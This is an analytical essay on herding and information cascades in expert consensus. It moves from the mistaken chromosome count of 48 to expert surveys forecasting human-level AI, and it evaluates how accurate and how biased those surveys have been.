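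Poor slides can account for Painter's error and for much of the agreement over the next three decades, but deference helped the error persist once better slides existed. Nobody can say how many of the forty-odd confirmations involved herding, because few observers recorded the counts they rejected.

Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan wanted to study the shapes of the chromosomes in embryonic lung cells, not to check the number. They grew the cells in culture, halted them in mid-division with the drug colchicine, swelled them with Hsu's treatment, and squashed them flat instead of slicing them. Of 265 cells, 261 had 46 chromosomes.

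Their count still involved judgment. They disregarded cells with fewer than 46 chromosomes because these looked damaged, and they suggested that the four doubtful counts of 47 or 48 might include strays from neighbouring cells. But the slides now left few counts in doubt. Even so, they declined to state that the human number was 46 until someone had checked the cells that produce sperm. Charles Ford and John Hamerton checked those cells the same year and also found 46.

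The wrong total had also distorted research on disease. In 1952 Ursula Mittwoch counted 24 chromosomes in sex cells from a man with Down's syndrome. That was half of 48, the accepted total, so it suggested that an abnormal number of chromosomes did not cause the syndrome. With the correct total of 46, her count would have suggested an extra chromosome, which Marthe Gautier and her colleagues found in 1958.

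### Information cascades

The Lund researchers set aside their own observations because so many others had reported something else. In 1992 two papers showed how sensible people can each do this until no one's own evidence affects the group's conclusion. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch called the result an information cascade, and Abhijit Banerjee published a closely related model of herd behaviour.

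Suppose people choose one after another between two restaurants, A and B, which seem equally good beforehand. A is in fact better. Each person has a private tip that is right two times in three, and can see what earlier people chose but not their tips.

1. The first person follows the tip, and so chooses A with probability 2/3.
2. The second person can work out the first person's tip from the choice. If the second tip agrees with it, the second person makes the same choice. If the tips conflict, they cancel out, and the second person tosses a coin.
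3. Both therefore choose A with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9. Both choose B with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they choose differently.
4. If they choose differently, their tips must have conflicted. The third person learns nothing from them and starts afresh, as the first person did.
5. If both choose A, the odds that A is better are 5 to 2. A tip for B has odds of only 2 to 1, so a third person who receives one still has odds of 5 to 4 in favour of A. The third person chooses A whatever the tip.
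6. The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen A in any case, and so learns nothing from that choice. The fourth is in the same position and also chooses A, as does everyone after that.

The same reasoning applies if the first two people choose B. Until a cascade starts, each new pair of people has a 7/9 chance of starting one, so the chance that none has started after ten people is (2/9)⁵, or about 1 in 1,850. Correct cascades outnumber wrong ones 5 to 2, so the crowd ends up in the worse restaurant 2 times in 7, however many people follow.

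A thousand people in a cascade thus provide no more evidence than the two who started it, and the cascade is right 71% of the time. If three people voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be right 74% of the time (20 times in 27). With 101 such voters, the majority would be wrong less than once in 3,000 votes.

In an extreme example from Banerjee, a hundred people think restaurant A is slightly more likely to be better than restaurant B, but 99 of them receive tips for B. The person with the tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels out the evidence from that choice, so they follow their initial preference and go to A. Everybody else also goes to A, although nearly all the evidence favours B.

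Cascades are also fragile. Because the odds stay at 5 to 2 no matter how long the queue is, somebody known to have two independent tips for B (odds of 4 to 1) would rationally break away, and others would follow. This fits how quickly geneticists switched to 46, although clear slides would probably have persuaded them anyway.

In the model, people see only each other's choices. Scientists also publish evidence, and Painter offered to share his material, so a scientific field should be better protected from herding than a queue of diners. This protection fails when researchers keep surprising observations to themselves. The Lund group's counts of 46 could influence only the people who had heard about them.

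### An experiment on seeing others' estimates

Unlike someone choosing between two restaurants, an expert estimating a date or probability can move part of the way towards other people's answers. Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues tested this influence in the 2011 study mentioned earlier. They divided 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve. Each student answered six questions about geography and crime in Switzerland, such as the length of the border with Italy, and gave five successive estimates for each. The researchers paid the students for accuracy.

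Between rounds, students saw none of the others' answers on two of the six questions, the group's average on two more, and every member's estimates on the last two. Where students could see others' answers, their estimates converged, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The researchers also measured bracketing by how close the truth was to the middle of each group's ranked estimates. Social influence shifted the estimates so that the truth lay nearer the edge of their range, and sometimes outside it, yet the students became more confident.

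The students already shared a directional error before they could influence one another. In the first round, when each answered alone, the median estimate was below the truth on all six questions, though on one by less than 1%. For the border, the median was 300 km and the true length is 734 km.

The students in the experiment estimated obscure facts. The average they saw was a poor guide because a few huge guesses had inflated it. Experts who exchange reasons as well as numbers might do better.

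### Consensus as evidence

Deferring to others is often the right choice. In the restaurant example, someone who relies on the tip alone is right 67% of the time, and someone who joins a cascade is right 71% of the time. The follower gains a little accuracy, but later diners lose a piece of evidence they could have used. A biologist in 1940 who counted 46 chromosomes on a bad slide, and knew of many reports of 48, also had good reason to suspect the slide.

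The biologist could have believed that humans have 48 chromosomes and still published the count of 46. Deference is harmful when it changes what people report, because readers then mistake a repeated opinion for a new observation.

Consensus among published studies is usually evidence for a claim. Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans tested this in 2019 with 51,292 claims from 3,363 biomedical articles. Each claim was about a drug's effect on a gene, such as lowering its activity. They compared the claims with results from a large automated programme of experiments that had measured such effects without regard to the literature. Claims from a single article replicated 19% more often than chance, and claims from several articles replicated 45.5% more often (95% confidence interval 22% to 74%).

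"Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results" (Danchev et al., 2019) examined 2,493 claims about drug-gene interactions for which the literature contained at least two findings. Claims from centralised communities, in which the same authors appeared on many of the articles and used similar methods, were less likely to replicate than claims from separate teams with more varied methods. Agreement was therefore stronger evidence when it came from people who had less in common.

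We would expect herding to produce this pattern, but the pattern does not establish herding. Researchers who share a method can publish the same false claim without deferring to anyone, as the biologists with sliced cells could. The team also did not assign researchers to communities at random, so subjects that attract tightly connected groups may be harder to study. The cause matters less to a reader deciding how far to trust an agreed result, because herding and shared methods both reduce the effective number of studies.

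### Whether AI experts know one another's views

AI researchers can herd towards colleagues' opinions only if they have some idea of what those opinions are. They usually answer surveys privately, so any influence has to come beforehand, from published forecasts, conversation or earlier surveys. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, tested how well experts could guess their peers' answers.

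In February and March 2025, 67 people took a survey about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They estimated the probability that a digital mind with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's would exist by 2040. They also guessed the median answer of the other participants in their field, and their pay depended partly on the accuracy of such guesses.

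| Group | People | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts underestimated their group's median by 18 percentage points, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). The digital-minds researchers also guessed too low, but their gap could easily be due to chance. The forecasters guessed too high, though there were only seven of them.

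In four of the five groups, the average guess lay between 30% and 34%, while the actual medians of those groups ranged from 15% to 50%. Participants may have had a rough idea of what experts in general think but little idea of what people in their own field think. If so, the philosophers' and scientists' accuracy was partly luck.

If the AI experts had moved their answers towards what they believed was the group's view, their answers would have fallen towards 32%. Such herding could not have produced the median of 50%, though it might have kept the median from being higher. Herding could affect forecasts of AI progress in the same way. If researchers privately expect rapid progress but believe their colleagues are more cautious, deferring to those colleagues would lead them to give later dates.

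Caviola and Saad offer four possible explanations for the wrong guesses. Participants may have believed they had special information or insight, or they may have thought their colleagues were too conservative. Professional pressure may discourage people from saying publicly that digital minds could arrive soon, which would make the view seem rarer than it is. Finally, people who expect digital minds soon may have been more likely to take part, and participants may not have accounted for this. In that case, the AI experts could have correctly guessed their field's opinion and been wrong only about the 18 who answered.

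If professional pressure explains the gap, AI experts would be in much the same position as the Lund biologists, with private views that their colleagues never hear. Selective participation would instead mean that they know their colleagues' views well enough to herd. Asking a random sample of the field the same two questions could help distinguish these explanations, since a gap due only to selective participation should largely disappear if most of the sample replied.

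Some participants deferred to published opinion. When Caviola and Saad asked for the reasoning behind the dates, one person cited the 2022 survey of AI researchers. Another started from a published figure of 0.1%, using it as the lower bound for 2030. These remarks show that earlier estimates can influence new ones, but Caviola and Saad did not measure how much they changed anyone's answer.

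## Forecasts of human-level AI from 1972 to 2013

Some forecasts of human-level AI are now old enough to check against events. In the earliest known survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. Michie (1973) published the answers as a graph in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* and cautioned that such predictions still had no objective basis. AI Impacts, a research project that collects AI forecasts, says in its summary, *Michie Survey*, that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

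Respondents seem to have had only five options. Sotala, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, gives these counts, which cover 63 people:

| Answer | Implied date | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1977 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 years | 1982 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 years | 1992 | 16 | 25% |
| 50 years | 2022 | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 26 | 41% |

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists nearly the same numbers as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably counts of people too.

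The 17 people who expected human-level AI within 20 years clearly expected it too soon. The 20 who answered "50 years" also named a date that has passed, but the coarse options make their error hard to measure. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, suggests that some of them may have had 35 years in mind and rounded up. Others may have rounded down from 60. Nothing that happens now can prove the remaining 26 wrong, because any arrival after 2022 fits their answer.

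The median answer in the 1972 poll was 50 years, or 2022, which may turn out to be fairly accurate. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that some forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's, within one to four years. If they are right, the median was at most eight years too early, and some answers were probably too early and others too late.

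Some famous individuals made much bolder forecasts. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* quotes two by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research. In 1957 he said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, so Simon was 30 years too early. In 1965 he said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which was at least 40 years too early. These are one man's statements, listed because they failed, so we can't infer from them how many of his colleagues agreed. The 1972 poll suggests that most computer scientists a few years later did not.

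### Is AI always twenty years away?

People often claim that forecasts always put human-level AI about twenty years away. One cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far away for a wrong forecast to embarrass them during their career.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the claim on 257 predictions that two researchers had collected for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies risks from advanced AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions that gave a timeline for human-level AI to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer in a survey. Where someone predicted only partial AI or superhuman AI, he used that date without adjusting it.

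Experts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of their 62 predictions (34%), and non-experts, such as journalists and amateurs, did so in 13 of 33 (39%). Armstrong and Sotala considered this cluster weak evidence that experts prefer that range. They were more troubled by the similarity between the two groups' horizons, which suggested that both were guessing in much the same way. But with samples this small, the two shares would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before we could confidently rule out chance. Armstrong and Sotala also acknowledge that similar horizons don't prove equal accuracy.

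The predictions gave little support to the rival idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

If forecasts made decades apart all put human-level AI the same number of years away, that would be a sign of shared error. Suppose that people say "twenty years" in 1970, 1990 and 2010, and that human-level AI arrives in 2030. The first forecast is then 40 years too early, the second is 20 years too early and the third is exactly right. The first two groups made the same kind of mistake a generation apart, and the third was right only because AI happened to arrive 20 years later. If people were gathering evidence about a real date, their estimates of the time remaining would usually shrink by about a year every year.

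But forecasters can be right even if their predicted date for AI keeps moving later. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited, will always give it a 50% chance of arriving within the next twenty years. If that belief is correct, AI still has a one in eight chance of not arriving for sixty years, because each twenty-year period has an even chance of passing without it. So a single long wait is only moderate evidence of bias.

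### Problems with the collected predictions

It is also doubtful that the horizon stayed at twenty years. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a revised version of the collection that leaves out duplicates, survey summaries, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years and entries that were not about general AI. It also includes some predictions missing from the original, for a total of 65. The year a prediction was made had a correlation of only 0.13 with the number of years it gave until AI. If forecasters had been converging on a fixed date, the correlation would have been strongly negative, so this result fits a receding horizon. However, most of the predictions date from the same twenty years, a short period for detecting a trend.

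All six predictions from before 1980 gave horizons shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time. Early public forecasters therefore seem to have expected a shorter wait for AI than later ones did.

Grace notes, however, that the 1972 poll had a median forecast of 50 years, longer than in almost all later surveys, which mostly gave 30 to 40 years. She concludes that AI researchers did not simply say "twenty years" every year after the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began. Armstrong's coding rule counts the poll as one prediction, although it includes more people than all the other pre-2005 predictions in the collection combined.

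Vague wording also makes some forecasts hard to date. Armstrong's midpoint rule can turn "within 100 years" into a forecast of 50 years and "in about 100 years" into a forecast of 100, though the speakers may have meant much the same thing. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which each person's statement implied that AI was more likely than not. This moved the median date in the revised collection from 2030 to 2037 and the mean, which a few extreme predictions strongly affect, from 2046 to 2067.

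Finally, the people who made predictions in 2010 were mostly not those who made them in 1970. If each generation of newcomers expects success in about twenty years, the field's predicted date can keep moving later even though nobody changes their mind. Surveying the same people twice can test this explanation. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 researchers who had answered a 2016 survey, and the researchers' combined date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. The predicted wait grew by 11 years with no new people in the sample, but with so few respondents the change could be due to chance.

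### Surveys from 2006 to 2013

Public predictions come from people who chose to speak, and those who expect AI soon have more exciting things to say. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, although about half of the surveys showed no clear difference. Surveys also have selection problems, because someone has to decide whom to ask.

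In 2006, 123 attendees of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% said it would take more than 50 years, another 41% said it would never happen, and 19% expected it within 50 years.

Three years later, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers trying to build AGI (*How long until human-level AI?*, 2011). The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires passing for a human in conversation. In a magazine summary of the survey, they wrote that their results broadly agreed with those of AI@50 (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, 2010). That is hard to accept, because 100 of the 123 people at Dartmouth had said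 more than 50 years or never. The Dartmouth question set a higher bar, but the groups also differed. Most of the Dartmouth researchers did not specialise in AGI, while the AGI-09 attendees were probably "highly selected for being optimistic" about timing, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

In *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom polled attendees of a conference on machine intelligence, including philosophers and computer scientists. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than the 2023 survey's definition of the same term. The table gives the median year for each probability.

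| Survey and group | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues: AGI conference | 21 | Unknown | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: machine intelligence conference | 35 | 41% | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom: AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
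| Müller and Bostrom: Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Müller and Bostrom: 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom: all four groups | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The 50% dates all fall between 2040 and 2050, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The groups at the 2009 and 2011 conferences overlapped considerably. Two of the four groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed came from conferences they had organised or hosted. Sandberg and Bostrom described their respondents as already self-selected and warned that some had come in groups whose members probably shared views.

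The results could easily miss people who doubted the whole idea of human-level AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply, but only three did. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected AI later, though three people are too few to settle the question. The medians also exclude anyone who answered "never", as 28 respondents did for the 90% date.

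### Researchers who work on general AI

AGI researchers gave 42% of the replies to Müller and Bostrom's survey, and their median date, 2040, was also the overall median. The medians of the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. Weighting the four groups equally by averaging their medians gives 2047. The overall median therefore depended partly on how many AGI researchers the organisers invited and how willing those researchers were to reply.

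The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is larger in public statements. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* finds a median of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for the others, though one group had only 13 people and the other 16. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) later found a difference in the same direction between conferences.

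AGI researchers may expect AI sooner because they know more about it, but selection could produce the same gap even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose that AGI will arrive in 2060, and that students' guesses follow a bell curve centred on that year with a standard deviation of 25 years. Students who expect it before 2060 enter the field, and the rest choose other careers. Those who enter will expect AGI in 2040 on average, and those who stay out will expect it in 2080. Those who enter will also agree more closely than the students as a whole, with a standard deviation of only 15 years. All their guesses are too early, so surveying more of them cannot correct the average.

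The same process can make a panel's dates too late. If people who expect rapid progress leave universities for companies whose staff rarely answer surveys, a survey of academics will lean towards later dates. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, observes that most early surveys drew mainly on either people who weren't AI scientists or enthusiasts for human-level AI. Neither group represents the whole field.

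### The direction of the early errors

All 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection were too early, because until human-level AI arrives, a forecast can fail only if its date passes. A forecast that is much too late still looks reasonable. A list of failures therefore can't show whether experts as a group tended to predict too early or too late.

The 1972 poll is better evidence because it includes the people who gave distant dates. A sizeable minority of respondents were decades too early, while the median forecast was probably only a little early. Simon's chess forecast is also informative, since computers did reach that milestone and he could have been wrong in either direction. Sandberg and Bostrom's survey included one question that resolved within weeks, on whether IBM's Watson computer would beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The median respondent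 gave it a 64.5% chance, and it won, but a single question is almost no evidence about calibration.

The errors that we can establish in forecasts from these decades come mostly from expecting AI too soon. If researchers in later surveys expected it too late, then AI experts do not have a fixed bias toward early dates. This matters when deciding whether to adjust current forecasts for patterns in old ones, a question Muehlhauser examined in 2016 for the funder Open Philanthropy. Correcting the 2022 survey's date of 2060 for the optimism of the 1960s would have moved it later. Sarma and colleagues note that the researchers' own estimate instead moved 13 years earlier within a year.

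## The Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016

In 2016 AI Impacts began a larger series of surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, and it repeated most of the questions in 2022 and 2023. The repeated questions show how researchers' forecasts changed, and enough time has passed to score some of the short-term forecasts from 2016.

The organisers invited people who had recently published at leading machine learning venues. They drew on NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and 2022, and on six venues in 2023. In 2023 they also offered each person $50, after a pilot in which the offer had substantially raised the response rate. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but the paper Grace and colleagues published in October 2025 reports only the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with 2016.

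| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labor, 50% chance | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

HLMI concerns tasks, whereas AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern what is feasible, not what employers adopt, and both exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

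Each respondent supplied three points on a curve. Half gave the number of years until the chance of the milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 years for HLMI, because of an old typing error that the organisers kept for consistency). The analysts fitted each person's three points with a gamma curve, which starts at zero on the survey date and rises towards 100%. They then averaged everyone's curves year by year and took the year in which the average reached 50%. For example, if three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 50% and 5%, the group's date would be 2047, although only one of them put the chance by that year at 50%.

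### Tasks and occupations

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI. Respondents to the 2023 survey put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, and the gap was more than 60 years in each of the other surveys.

The difference is just as clear in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reports that the 2023 respondents gave median probabilities of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL within 20 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports corresponding medians of 10% and 0.01%. The 2016 respondents also gave a median of 40 years until HLMI and 50 years until the automation of one occupation, AI researcher, even though HLMI would include everything an AI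 researcher does.

Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for FAOL than for HLMI. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their answers later. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In their preprint, they add that some respondents may have associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or may have estimated when employers would actually replace workers.

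If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a shared error that the questionnaire produced, and at least one of the dates must be off by 34 years or more. If respondents took the questions to describe different events, both dates could be right, but a reader who wants a forecast of "human-level AI" still has to choose between 2047 and 2116.

### Years and probabilities

The other framing effect is smaller. Respondents predicted HLMI sooner when asked to name years (17 years away in the 2023 survey) than when asked to name probabilities (34 years away). The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same pattern. In 2016, the median respondent who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median respondent who named probabilities gave it only a 30% chance in that time.

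The effect is less regular for narrow tasks. Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 forecasts, compared the two formats for ten tasks. Naming probabilities produced later forecasts for five tasks, the same for three and earlier ones for two.

Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. This helps if HLMI arrives between the two groups' dates. If it arrives before 2040 or after 2057, both dates will be wrong in the same direction, and the combined date will be less accurate than the closer one.

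### Adamczewski's reanalysis

The organisers combined the two formats but kept HLMI and FAOL separate. Adamczewski argues that readers will remember a single number anyway, and that publishing two lets them pick the one that suits them. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 survey, six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both, and the rest gave neither. The HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two, therefore circulates more widely, and people who have read it may start from it when they make their own forecasts.

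Adamczewski pooled the answers to both questions with equal weight. He also took the median of the individual curves instead of their mean.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His reading of the FAOL curve gives 2110, where the published paper has 2116.)

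The date of 2073 is a compromise between two question wordings, so it is no more authoritative than 2047. It is closer to the truth only if the truth lies somewhere in the middle. The narrow range in the last row also comes from the method, not from agreement among respondents. For years such as 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents thought FAOL almost certain and another thought it almost impossible. The mean of such answers stays near the middle for centuries, while the median moves quickly from one group to the other. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. In his combined forecast, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

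A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through three points, and more than 15% of the fits were very poor. In one case, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed, because the fitting errors differed from person to person and mostly cancelled. Wording effects did not cancel because they moved everyone in a group the same way.

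### A shift of 13 years

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, about fourteen months apart, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, because among respondents who named years, the typical wait for HLMI fell by about 12 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 17. The change of venues doesn't explain the shift either, since the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave almost the same HLMI date as the others. Question wording also doesn't explain it, because even the 2023 format that produced later dates gave a shorter wait (34 years) than both formats combined in 2022 (37 years).

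The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL from 142 years to 93, about 35% in each case. Different people answered the two questions, so something must have influenced the field as a whole. Between the surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, other companies released rival systems, and two widely publicised open letters warned of the dangers of AI. Researchers may have learned from the new systems or been swayed by a change of mood, and the survey cannot separate these influences.

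If HLMI has a fixed date that both groups were trying to estimate, at least one group's average was off by 6.5 years or more. Events may also have changed the date itself. If ChatGPT's success attracted investment that will bring HLMI forward, the 2022 respondents missed something they could hardly have foreseen, which would not be a bias.

### Predictable revisions

A revision suggests that the earlier forecast was unreasonable if someone could have predicted the revision's direction. A large revision alone does not show this. Suppose a researcher gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, but expects to say either 60% or 50% next year, with equal probability. The average is 55%, so the researcher should already say 55%. A consistent forecaster's probability for a fixed date equals the average of the probabilities they expect to give later. If a group's probabilities keep moving the same way, and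 an observer could have predicted this, the group has a directional bias.

The rule for forecast dates is slightly different. As with older predictions of human-level AI, a long run of shifts to later dates can be consistent with good forecasting, but a long run of shifts to earlier dates is harder to reconcile with it.

The three surveys do not form such a run. The 50% date for HLMI moved earlier twice, by one year and then by 13. The 10% date moved four years later and then two years earlier. The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, and then 48 years earlier. In 2022, someone extrapolating the latest changes would have expected the HLMI date to stay roughly the same and the FAOL date to move later.

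Short-term forecasts moved later on the whole. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 narrow tasks with those from the 2016 survey, and in the later surveys 15 had later dates and three had earlier ones. Part of this shift was unavoidable, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears that the 2016 respondents expected progress too soon. The median respondent who named years in 2016 had put eight of the survey's 32 tasks less than six years away, and by 2022 those dates had passed. The organisers asked about the tasks again whether or not machines had already mastered them, and a gamma curve that starts on the survey date cannot reach 50% before that date. The forecast for such a task therefore had to move later even if the original had been exactly right.

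From 2022 to 2023, the forecast dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. The forecast for HLMI therefore moved much more than the forecasts for the tasks leading up to it, at least when measured in years, whether one uses Adamczewski's figures for HLMI or the organisers'.

One pattern in the answers gives a reason to expect forecasts to move earlier again. In each survey, more than half of the respondents said that their own area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and fewer than a fifth said the opposite. The organisers also asked how far the area had come towards human-level performance during that time. They extended each person's rate of progress in a straight line, so someone who reported covering 20% of the distance in five years would need another 20 years. On this calculation, the median area in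 2023 would reach human level in 19 years, which is shorter than the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI directly. If progress keeps accelerating, it would take less than 19 years.

This argument is only suggestive. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it should arrive later than human-level performance in a typical area. Researchers may also misjudge how much of the distance remains, particularly if the last part is the hardest.

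Forecasts also vary with respondents' backgrounds. In 2016, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. In 2023, the Asian group's date was 11 years earlier than the date for all other regions combined. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference by time in the field or number of citations. People educated in the same region seem to share an influence that shifts their forecasts in the same direction, and the survey's overall date depends partly on how many respondents come from each group.

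### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

In February 2023, six and a half years after the first survey, Levermore checked whether the forecasts were right, using the median answers on all 32 narrow tasks from respondents who had given their forecasts as years.

The survey called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to. Levermore therefore took the chance respondents had given each task of being feasible within five and a half years of the survey, and checked whether any publicly known system had done it within the following year. He estimated that respondents expected about nine tasks to be feasible by then, and judged that ten were. Several judgments were close, and his 90% confidence interval for the number achieved was 7 to 15.

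The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Levermore then recalculated the score after lengthening or shortening all the waits by the same factor.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All waits 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| All waits 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Actual forecasts | 0.21 |
| All waits divided by 1.2 | 0.24 |
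| All waits divided by 1.5 | 0.29 |

(His summary gives the first score as 0.26.) If the respondents had generally expected progress too late, shortening the predicted waits should have improved the score, but both shortening and lengthening them made it worse. This is the most direct evidence against a general directional bias in the survey's short-term forecasts up to early 2023.

The comparison is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Levermore rounded each chance down to the nearest figure that respondents had stated, so if they gave a task 10% at three years and 50% at ten, he scored it as 10%. Longer or shorter waits therefore change the score only for tasks that move from one stated figure to another, and a few such tasks can decide the comparison. The tasks also resemble one another, so their 32 outcomes contain much less information than 32 independent ones would.

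Someone who had given every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that machines achieved, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, so the respondents deserve credit for judging the overall pace. The score is weaker evidence that they knew which tasks machines would achieve first. Levermore tested this by shuffling the forecasts among the tasks, which gave a worse score of 0.31, but he reported only one shuffle.

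His results for individual tasks show two errors that offset each other. Drawing straight lines between the stated points gives an expected total of about nine tasks, the same as his estimate. About four of these were expected among the ten tasks that involved playing games or controlling robots, and five among the other 22, most of which involved language, code, mathematics or images. Machines could do only one of the ten, winning at poker, and nine of the 22. If the tasks were independent, each gap would be a little more than two standard deviations.

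Respondents had given machines at least an even chance of succeeding at eight of the tasks. Machines failed at four of these: beating the best StarCraft players from a video of the screen, playing new levels of Angry Birds better than any human, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Machines also succeeded at six tasks that respondents had thought less likely than not, including writing simple Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. Respondents mostly overestimated progress on games and robots and mostly underestimated it on language and code, so the total they predicted was almost exactly right.

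### Outcomes by December 2026

Levermore's cutoff came just before large advances in language models, and the difference between fields has since grown. The table compares later outcomes with the 2016 answers in both formats, except for the long-unsolved mathematical problem. The organisers added that problem in 2023, and Grace and colleagues give a combined forecast of 27 years for it.

| Task | 50% date, from people who named years | Chance by 2026, from people who named probabilities | First achieved |
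|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2026 | 50% | By February 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2023 | 25% | 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 5% | 2025 |
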